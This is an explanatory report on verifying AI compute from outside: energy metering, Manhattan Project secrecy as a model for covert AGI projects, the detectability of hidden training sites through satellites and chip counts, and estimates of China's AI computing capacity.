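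total energy = declared operations × energy for each + undeclared operations × energy for each + overhead

An electricity meter records only a site's total use, and the same reading can fit very different amounts of computation. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Within 16-bit arithmetic it still varied twofold, partly because the energy depends on the numbers being multiplied.

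The paper measures undeclared work as a fraction of what the machine could do over the same period at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity could go unnoticed, and the calculation allows up to 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. Further checks and assumptions about the undeclared work reduce it to 0.059, but one of those checks requires a reliable way to observe the chip's clock speed, which inspectors don't yet have.

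Even 0.059 of a very large site's theoretical capacity is a lot of computation. At Colossus 2, that 5.9 percent would be enough for a run of Grok 4's size in about 45 days, or 90 if the capacity is counted in 16-bit arithmetic. This is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't give a version of its formula for a whole facility. The pattern of power use over time is a much better sign of training than total energy use is of the amount of computation.

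### Input, activity and capability

Neither kind of measurement identifies the model. Two companies could train different models on the same chips with much the same rhythm, and a better training method needn't change the building or its power supply. A method that halved the computation needed for a given ability would double what the developer could get from every chip in the building, but observers would still count the same number of fans.

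A model's performance is even harder to judge from outside. Evaluators could tell that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 only because both companies had released their models. For an unreleased model, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses or its employees leak.

Outsiders can estimate a project's input (compute) well, usually to within a factor of 1.4 for a site's IT power. They know little about the project's activity (who is using the chips and for what) unless the companies disclose it or let someone install a meter. They can hardly estimate the project's output (what the finished model can do) until people outside the company can test the model.

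## How secret was the Manhattan Project, and could a state repeat it for AGI?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual example of a government hiding something enormous. For about three years, the government kept the project's purpose from most of the hundreds of thousands of Americans who saw part of it. They knew where it was, how big it was and that it used a great deal of electricity, which is roughly what an outsider knows about a large data center today.

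### Half a million workers

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, the number most accounts give, but far more people worked on the project over time. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein cites a once-secret personnel report that shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though this may count some people twice. He estimates that making the bombs took half a million people, or one American in 250. In an average month, about 20 percent of the construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge left, taking with them knowledge of whatever they had seen.

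Most of them worked at those two sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the rare kind of uranium a bomb needs, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. The laboratory that designed the bombs, at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was so small that it barely shows on Wellerstein's graph.

The army took 59,000 acres for Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy's official history, Gosling (2010), *The Manhattan Project*. Planners expected about 13,000 residents, but by the end of the war Oak Ridge was the fifth-largest town in Tennessee. The Hanford site covered more than 400,000 acres, where 1,500 people lived, according to OSTI's *Hanford Site Acquisition*, another Department of Energy history. The National Park Service reports that on 6 March 1943 these residents received letters telling them to leave within 30 days. People in the area therefore knew from the start that the government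 had a large project there.

The electricity is where the histories disagree. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the project's Tennessee headquarters, wrote in 1987 that Oak Ridge had consumed one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States. Gosling repeats this, and so does a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*. Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked it and found it badly wrong. In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 megawatts. The whole country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in a typical month, so the share was

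200 / 22,700 ≈ 0.9 percent

One-seventh would have been about 4,400 megawatts, but the site's power lines could carry only 310. Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier, since 310 megawatts was about an eighth of its capacity.

Even the smaller figure was too large to hide from the utilities. In January 1943 a federal agency asked the Bonneville Power Administration to supply what the Northwest Power and Conservation Council calls a "mystery load" at Hanford, then a tiny farming community. Bonneville's engineers knew that something there would need a lot of power, but nobody told them what it was.

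### How the purpose stayed hidden

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied above all on compartmentalization. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss it only with certain supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Many workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

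Scientists found the secrecy hard to work with. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials set up Los Alamos partly because they thought universities leaked too much. But its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings there, because people who couldn't compare notes couldn't solve the hardest problems. As a result, the people who understood the bomb best were in one place and talking to each other.

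Press censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship gave editors lists of topics to avoid and could rebuke them for printing a story, but it couldn't fine them. Groves's staff relied heavily on patriotism, which would presumably be less effective in peacetime.

The project was harder to hide from Congress, which had to supply the money. At first, officials used funds that Congress had voted for other purposes. In 1944 they asked a few congressional leaders for $800 million and hid it in the military budget under "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew, according to Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the floor debate records and found nobody asking about the item.

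A year later, Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, warned that members of Congress were getting restless about a project on which they could "find out nothing officially". Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, thought talk was inevitable with 120,000 people on the payroll. Constituents had been writing to their representatives about waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman had already tried to visit Hanford, and the War Department had turned it away.

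Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who inspected military sites, had become suspicious of Oak Ridge because the army wouldn't let him in. In February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough list of what the project had spent on land, housing, roads and factories, which would not have revealed that it was building a bomb.

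### What leaked, and to whom

Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

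*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a *Cleveland Press* column of 13 March 1944 as the worst press leak, because a spy could have learned from it where to look and whom to look for. The columnist, John Raper, had just vacationed in New Mexico. He described a guarded "Forbidden City" called Los Alamos, with 5,000 to 6,000 inhabitants, named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and passed on reports of huge explosions. He had only local guesses about its purpose, including poison gas and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

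Germany and Japan don't seem to have acted on the story. Wellerstein thinks luck had a lot to do with this, since so many clues were available. The History News Network quotes him as saying it was something of an "open secret" in Washington that the army was working on an atomic super-weapon.

The Soviet Union did much better at detecting the bomb research. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 and noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that a bomb depends on. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin that April. He could work this out without agents or photographs because he had some idea of who should have been publishing. His letter wasn't Moscow's first clue, since Soviet agents in Britain had reported on bomb research in 1941.

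Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, separately passed on information about its design. Groves's security force opened mail and listened to telephone calls, but it caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). The security force's own wartime history wrongly claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

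The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public, most of Congress and apparently the Axis powers, but not from the Soviet Union, the foreign government that tried hardest to learn about it. Compartmentalization did little to stop the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall because both needed the information they stole for their work.

### A smaller crowd and a bigger power bill

A state that wanted to build AGI the way the United States built the atomic bomb would need a different mix of resources. The table compares the Manhattan Project with the large AI sites described earlier. The Abilene headcount covers people on site in July 2025, and the Colossus 2 power figure excludes cooling.

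| | Manhattan Project | A large AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Oak Ridge, 59,000 acres; Hanford, more than 400,000 | Stargate Abilene, 875 acres |
| People | 125,310 at the peak, all sites | Stargate Abilene, about 3,000 |
| Electricity | Oak Ridge, up to 310 MW | Colossus 2, 946 MW |
| Cost | $2.2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars | New Carlisle, about $39 billion |

One AI training site costs about as much as the whole Manhattan Project and needs three times the power Oak Ridge used. But it takes up a tiny fraction of the land and needs far fewer people, which helps with secrecy because the project's leaks came from people.

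Satellites would make such a project much harder to hide today. Germany had no way of photographing the Manhattan Project's Tennessee site in 1943, but anyone can now buy a sharp satellite image of it. A government that wanted to conceal an AGI training site would have to bury or disguise the building, and its heat would still be hard to hide.

A state might not need to conceal the data center where it builds AGI. In 1943 no company was enriching uranium for customers, so anyone who understood what Oak Ridge was doing would have known why. A gigawatt data center could pass as commercial, because companies are already building several. The state could put its AGI project inside an ordinary commercial one and sign a confidential lease. Outsiders knew that Anthropic had taken over the computing at the first Colossus only because the companies said so. About a tenth of Colossus 2 would be enough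 to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in a little over two months. Someone metering the site's power might detect the training, but would expect to find it there anyway. This cover depends on a large AI industry, so a country with only a few big AI sites would have less of it.

Money would also be easier to hide. In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project spent $939 million, or about 0.4 percent of US GDP, according to a table from the official historians that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Private companies are spending more than three times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and they don't need Congress to approve the money in secret. At the rental cost given earlier, twenty training runs of Grok 4's size would cost a little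 over 1 percent of a year's US defense budget.

Officials would still have to account for the payments somewhere. People in Congress told Edmondson that it could no longer keep such a secret, because some member would reveal it for the publicity. She was less sure, because senior members of the intelligence and military committees tend to keep quiet and some CIA activities already don't appear in the spending bills.

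Chip orders might expose a secret project, depending on the buyer. Only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and a project on this scale would need hundreds of thousands of them. An order that size from an unknown agency would attract attention, but the same order from Microsoft or Amazon would look normal. Epoch AI's database also misses enough of the world's AI computing that another site the size of Colossus 2 could be absent from it.

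### Where did the researchers go?

Flerov's method would seriously threaten such a project. AI researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and change jobs, often moving to a competitor. If several hundred of the best ones stopped in the same month, a rival intelligence agency could infer that a secret project had begun, as Flerov did.

If researchers stopped publishing, it would be less noticeable than it was in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret. The state could also leave researchers in their current jobs and offices, where they would look like anyone else working on a confidential product and might even keep publishing minor papers.

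Stopping people from leaving, or from talking once they had left, would be much harder for a peacetime AGI project in California than it was for the Manhattan Project. The army had remote sites, control over travel and a cooperative press, and it could appeal to loyalty in a war that nearly everyone supported. An AGI project would have nondisclosure agreements, security clearances and the threat of prosecution, but its staff would have friends at rival companies. Keeping it secret for a few months seems quite possible, but three years seems much less likely unless a war or another emergency made people more willing to keep quiet.

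### The modern proposals

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, brought the idea of an American state project to a wide audience in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. He argued that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and that the government would step in once it understood the stakes. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location while companies and the government build an enormous cluster. He most wanted to protect the secrecy of the model weights and training methods, and had no plan to hide the cluster itself.

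In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It asked Congress to give AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies. The proposal resembles the Manhattan Project in urgency and budget but not in secrecy, since the commission announced the goal publicly, where China could see it.

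*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, contains the most detailed plan for security. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and concluded that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab. They think China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies don't spy on American companies.

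Harris and Harris want a new gigawatt-scale data center with security built in from the start. They focus mainly on keeping out spies and saboteurs, and they cover everything from the staff to the origin of the electrical parts. Their claim that every company has been penetrated is stronger than the evidence they make public. They cite real cases, such as a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms, but these don't show that theft has happened at every company. The rest of their case depends largely on anonymous interviews and passages they redacted.

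In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program whose urgency he compared to that of the Manhattan Project. Its stated purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The government announced the program openly, and AGI is not its official goal.

### Objections

These proposals face a trade-off between hiding the project's existence and protecting its findings. A project in a commercial data center would be harder to detect, but it would inherit the building's weaknesses, including the Chinese-made components that worry Harris and Harris. A purpose-built site would be much better protected, but foreign governments could identify it by its fences, guards and unusual purchasing, and it might also invite sabotage. The Manhattan Project tried to do both, but the Soviet Union found out about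 the project and stole the design.

Staffing is a problem too. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, whom they consider a security risk. Excluding them would deprive the project of many of its best people and might lead some of them to work for China. Strict compartmentalization would slow down the remaining researchers, as Oppenheimer's scientists complained, but relaxing it would give more people the kind of access that Fuchs and Hall used to pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

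Secrecy also affects who controls the project. Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. That is a good way to build a factory quickly, but it is much less attractive if the product might give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else, including the rest of the government. Harris and Harris acknowledge this risk and call for oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the system unchecked. Such oversight needs people who know what the project is doing and are free to object, whereas in 1945 Patterson answered a persistent congressman with a list of road and housing costs.

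Secrecy can also keep a race going after the other side has dropped out. The Americans began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared a German bomb, but Germany made little progress toward one during the war, and Allied investigators didn't establish this until 1944. A secret American AGI project would leave Chinese leaders similarly uncertain. They could see the data centers and notice which researchers had stopped publishing, but they would have good reason to assume the worst about what they couldn't see.

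## Could a frontier-scale training site be hidden today?

A secret AGI project could run inside a publicly known commercial data center. Hiding the building itself is harder, and how much harder depends mainly on its size.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory examined how well outsiders could find sites with the computing power of 100 to 100,000 H100s. They put the threshold for detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. If nobody is trying to hide it, a site above that size should show up in satellite images, while a much smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

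Ten megawatts, about a hundredth of Colossus 2's power, is enough to run 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the training-time formula, at 40 percent utilization, these could repeat GPT-4's training in a month but would need two years to repeat Grok 4's.

### Why small sites blend in

Smaller training sites are harder to identify by their cooling equipment because it looks more like the equipment on other buildings. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison with commercial buildings in the United States.

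| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings |

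A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small rarely has a row of cooling towers beside it. The chillers for a site with 1,000 could be mistaken for those of a hospital or a hotel. A site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The percentages alone don't show a sharp drop between the two larger sizes, since chillers are about as rare on buildings in general as cooling towers are on small buildings. The argument depends more on the equipment's size. A 10-megawatt site needs tall cooling towers on the ground, while other commercial buildings often have smaller ones on the roof. Real sites also vary. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled chillers, which analysts recognized because there were more than a hundred.

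Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and can take them from the side, but these pictures still show only the outside of a building. The flights also need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a site can refuse.

Electricity records provide another kind of evidence, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses have loads similar to those of the smallest of these data centers.

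A steady 10-megawatt load therefore narrows the search but doesn't identify an AI site on its own. It is much more useful combined with images, because a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small factory deserves a closer look. But observers need the utility's help to get the power records, and a hostile government is unlikely to allow that.

Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Epoch AI expects some data centers to be so obscure that no news story, rumor or existing database mentions them, according to 404 Media.

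### Four missed data centers

The best test of the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to find data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are very few. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites it was tested on, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. In a real search, a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give analysts a thousand false leads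 to check for every million buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. The analysis shows that satellites can find 10-megawatt sites, but it doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

More seriously, these estimates assume the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. An underground site would be hidden from cameras, but it would still need power and give off heat, and nearby sensors might detect its vibrations. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land, partly because large training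 runs need constant hands-on repairs.

The top of that range is about what xAI used to train Grok 4, so a determined state might be able to hide a site that was at the frontier in 2025. The largest sites now have about ten times as much computing power, which makes a hidden rival to them much less plausible. But a smaller hidden site could still be dangerous, and the size needed will shrink as algorithms improve.

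### Counting the chips

Observers can also work from the number of chips in the world. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC produces nearly all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist and subtract those whose owners they know:

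largest possible hidden cluster = all chips made − chips accounted for

A secret data center can contain only chips that have been made and aren't in known data centers, however well the building is hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten took their numbers from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.4 million to miscellaneous owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They use the word "chips", but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch normally uses for world totals.

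Many of the miscellaneous owners are known. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity. Other miscellaneous owners include national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips.

A million H100-equivalents is slightly less than Colossus 2 has. The count therefore makes a hidden site several times the size of Colossus 2 very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one almost as large. Building one that large would mean collecting nearly every unaccounted-for chip in the world in one place, so the largest hidden cluster, if there is one, is probably much smaller.

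The bound is also less firm than the subtraction makes it look. Epoch estimated each company's share from financial reports, analysts and news stories, rather than by tracing individual chips to their owners. The million is a small difference between large estimates, and a 5 percent error in the world total would be another million.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI doesn't estimate which countries the chips are in, and its database of sites covers only a minority of the world's AI computing. A government working with a large cloud company might be able to use chips that the calculation treats as accounted for.

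The total is also out of date. It had only just passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It has probably grown well beyond 20.2 million since Koopmanschap and Barten did their calculation. If one chip in twenty is still unaccounted for, the largest possible hidden cluster grows with the total. Epoch has also begun to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China, which its main figure for China leaves out.

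The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before a treaty took effect, it could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The group gives this range an 80 percent chance of being right. A reader's comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate.

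Applied to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that estimate would give between 20,000 and 280,000. The conversion is rough because the estimate is for a future scenario in which the United States has competent policies for catching such diversions. The group also says its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Still, the range overlaps with the sizes Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out.

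### Could many small sites do the work of one?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers. One of their reasons is that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites train one model together. If a run can be spread over many buildings, each might be too small to spot in satellite images.

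The main limit is communication, because connections between buildings are much slower than the cables inside a data center. Take a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each. Sending all of them once over a link of 25 gigabits per second, faster than almost any home connection, takes

16 × 10¹² bits / 25 × 10⁹ bits per second = 640 seconds

or more than ten minutes. In a single data center, a full round of calculation and exchange may take about a second. A distributed run has to communicate much less, which makes training less efficient, so it needs more chips or more time for the same result.

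Distributing the training also creates many more places where someone might notice it. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines this risk. MIRI, where Yudkowsky once pictured AGI emerging from a basement, now proposes an international agreement requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. One of its researchers simulated training over the internet and found that the proposal didn't deal well enough with networks of smaller clusters. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, which according to the simulation would force a violator to use five times as many locations and spend nearly twice as much.

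A secret run at frontier scale would then need tens of thousands of locations, and MIRI gives three reasons to expect someone to catch it. Governments would have located nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, so few would be available. Technicians would have to visit every location, and any of them could report it in return for protection and a reward. Inspectors who found one location might also find evidence leading to the others.

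Simple arithmetic supports the point about technicians. Suppose each location has a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed during the run, independently of the others. With 1,000 locations, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 locations, it is less than one in 20,000. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and exposing one location wouldn't necessarily expose the network, but keeping that many locations secret at once is clearly very difficult.

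MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems reasonable if its agreement is in force, but today no government has located nearly all the chips, and inspectors have no right to visit a foreign data center. The simulation is also uncertain, because it extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs that nobody has tried.

MIRI's argument is weaker against a moderate number of larger sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about data centers with around 5,000 chips each, which might be small enough to escape satellites, while far fewer people would have to keep the secret than with tens of thousands of tiny sites. Counting chips is the better defense against these data centers, because a training run needs at least as many chips when they are spread out as when they are together, so the missing chips are no easier to explain.

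### How long did hidden nuclear sites stay hidden?

Nobody has yet exposed a secret frontier training site, so there is no record of how often outsiders find them. The closest comparison is nuclear weapons programs, especially three sites built in secret since 2000.

The Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz became publicly known in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group described it at a press conference in Washington. It had been under construction for about two years and hadn't yet enriched any uranium. American intelligence had probably noticed it earlier.

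Iran put its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Work was under way by about 2006. In September 2009 Iran admitted that it was building another enrichment plant, apparently because it realized that American, British and French intelligence agencies knew about it. The agencies had been watching Fordow for some time, and the three countries' leaders revealed it a few days after Iran's admission. Fordow didn't begin enriching uranium until more than two years later.

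Syria kept its reactor at Al Kibar secret for longer. It began construction around 2001. American analysts later saw the building in satellite images but couldn't establish what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, and bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started.

In all three cases, foreign governments learned of the site before it could produce material for a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds the same pattern more widely. International inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared sites, especially before the 1990s, because they concentrated on declared ones, but every country involved abandoned its weapons program or was found out before it had a bomb.

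Human sources were often more useful than cameras. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call informants the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material. They note that even repressive governments such as Iraq's and North Korea's have had high-level defectors. An undeclared training site would also have engineers, suppliers and former employees, any of whom might talk.

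It is hard to derive a probability of detection from this record. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model on a 90 percent chance of detection, a figure taken from International Atomic Energy Agency standards. That figure is a target for detecting when a country diverts a significant amount of nuclear material, not a measured success rate for finding secret buildings. Nobody has such a rate for data centers either.

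In some ways, a large training site should be easier to find than Natanz or Fordow. Modern enrichment plants use far less electricity and give off far less heat than a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

In other ways, a secret training site would be harder to detect than a secret uranium enrichment plant. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyze years later, but a training run leaves no such residue. Data centers and chips are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and research into better methods needs relatively few chips. Analysts who find a suspicious data center also have to show that it isn't an ordinary commercial one.

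The biggest difference is that foreign governments had years to find these nuclear sites, because the sites took years to build and start up. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days, and by the calculation given earlier, training Grok 4 there would take about 73 more. A secret site would probably take longer, since its builders couldn't order equipment openly or bring in crews as freely. But even if construction and training took twice as long, the model would be finished in just over a year, compared with the two years between the start of construction at Natanz and the press conference.

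## What can intelligence agencies learn about a rival from its data centers?

Most of China's large data centers aren't hidden. In Horinger, a traditional livestock district in Inner Mongolia, the street lamps advertise "China's Cloud Valley", and officials list 62 data center projects, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A foreign intelligence agency can easily find such a place, but has a harder time working out how much computing power is there, who uses it, and how much more China has elsewhere.

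### One Huawei campus

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their estimates, but outside researchers do similar work with commercial images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines the Horinger campus of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. It estimates that the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

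The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed they don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have much more cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI, which published the study, checked this figure against the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

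Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. The evidence included parked cars, water vapor above a cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" around the fans in satellite images. The ghosts appear because the camera records each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 MW of IT power for the three buildings. This is lower than the cooling alone would suggest, because Epoch reduced its estimates to match a report that only about 76 percent of racks in the Horinger area were occupied. For all four buildings, that gives

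286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The fourth building accounts for the other 46 MW or so, and Epoch expects it to start up in December.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from what Huawei was selling, assuming that chips went into use four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. No image shows these chips, but it is fairly safe to assume that Huawei fills its own data center with its own products.

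Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. This suggests that China is short of good chips rather than electricity, which is the intended effect of US export controls on advanced chips. The conclusion would hold even at an estimate of 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, which is less than 13 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

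A training run that was at the frontier in 2025 still seems possible at Horinger. By the training-time formula, 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization could repeat Grok 4's training in about 90 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would take about six months. That may be the fairer comparison because the 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for training, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains. Huawei's less mature software would probably slow the run further.

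Agencies also can't judge a whole country's computing power from one campus. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one of them, in the city of Ulanqab, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. A single Chinese developer might use several such sites, or chips in another country.

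### Adding up a country's chips

National estimates therefore usually start from chips rather than buildings:

national compute = domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

The table shows the results from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed count by a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
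|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Horinger has about 3 percent of the computing power that China can use, and Colossus 2 alone has 40 percent as much as all of China.

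The range for the total was calculated by adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the true 90 percent range would be narrower. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only to be within an order of magnitude. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing it takes to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but with errors this wide it could be luck.

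Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million units of the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, but together these equal only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20's fast memory makes it better at inference than one would expect from that total.

Most of the domestic figure comes from Chinese chipmakers' reports, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of it. The figure is probably already too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce another 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

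Nobody reports smuggled chips, so ChinaTalk estimated their number with a simulation based on known cases. Its central estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised this to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A 30 percent increase from one case suggests how little is known about the cases that haven't come out.

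Satellites help least with capacity rented abroad, the largest of the four. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, built by Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A satellite can photograph the building but can't show what share of the chips Chinese customers rent, which is set by contract. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

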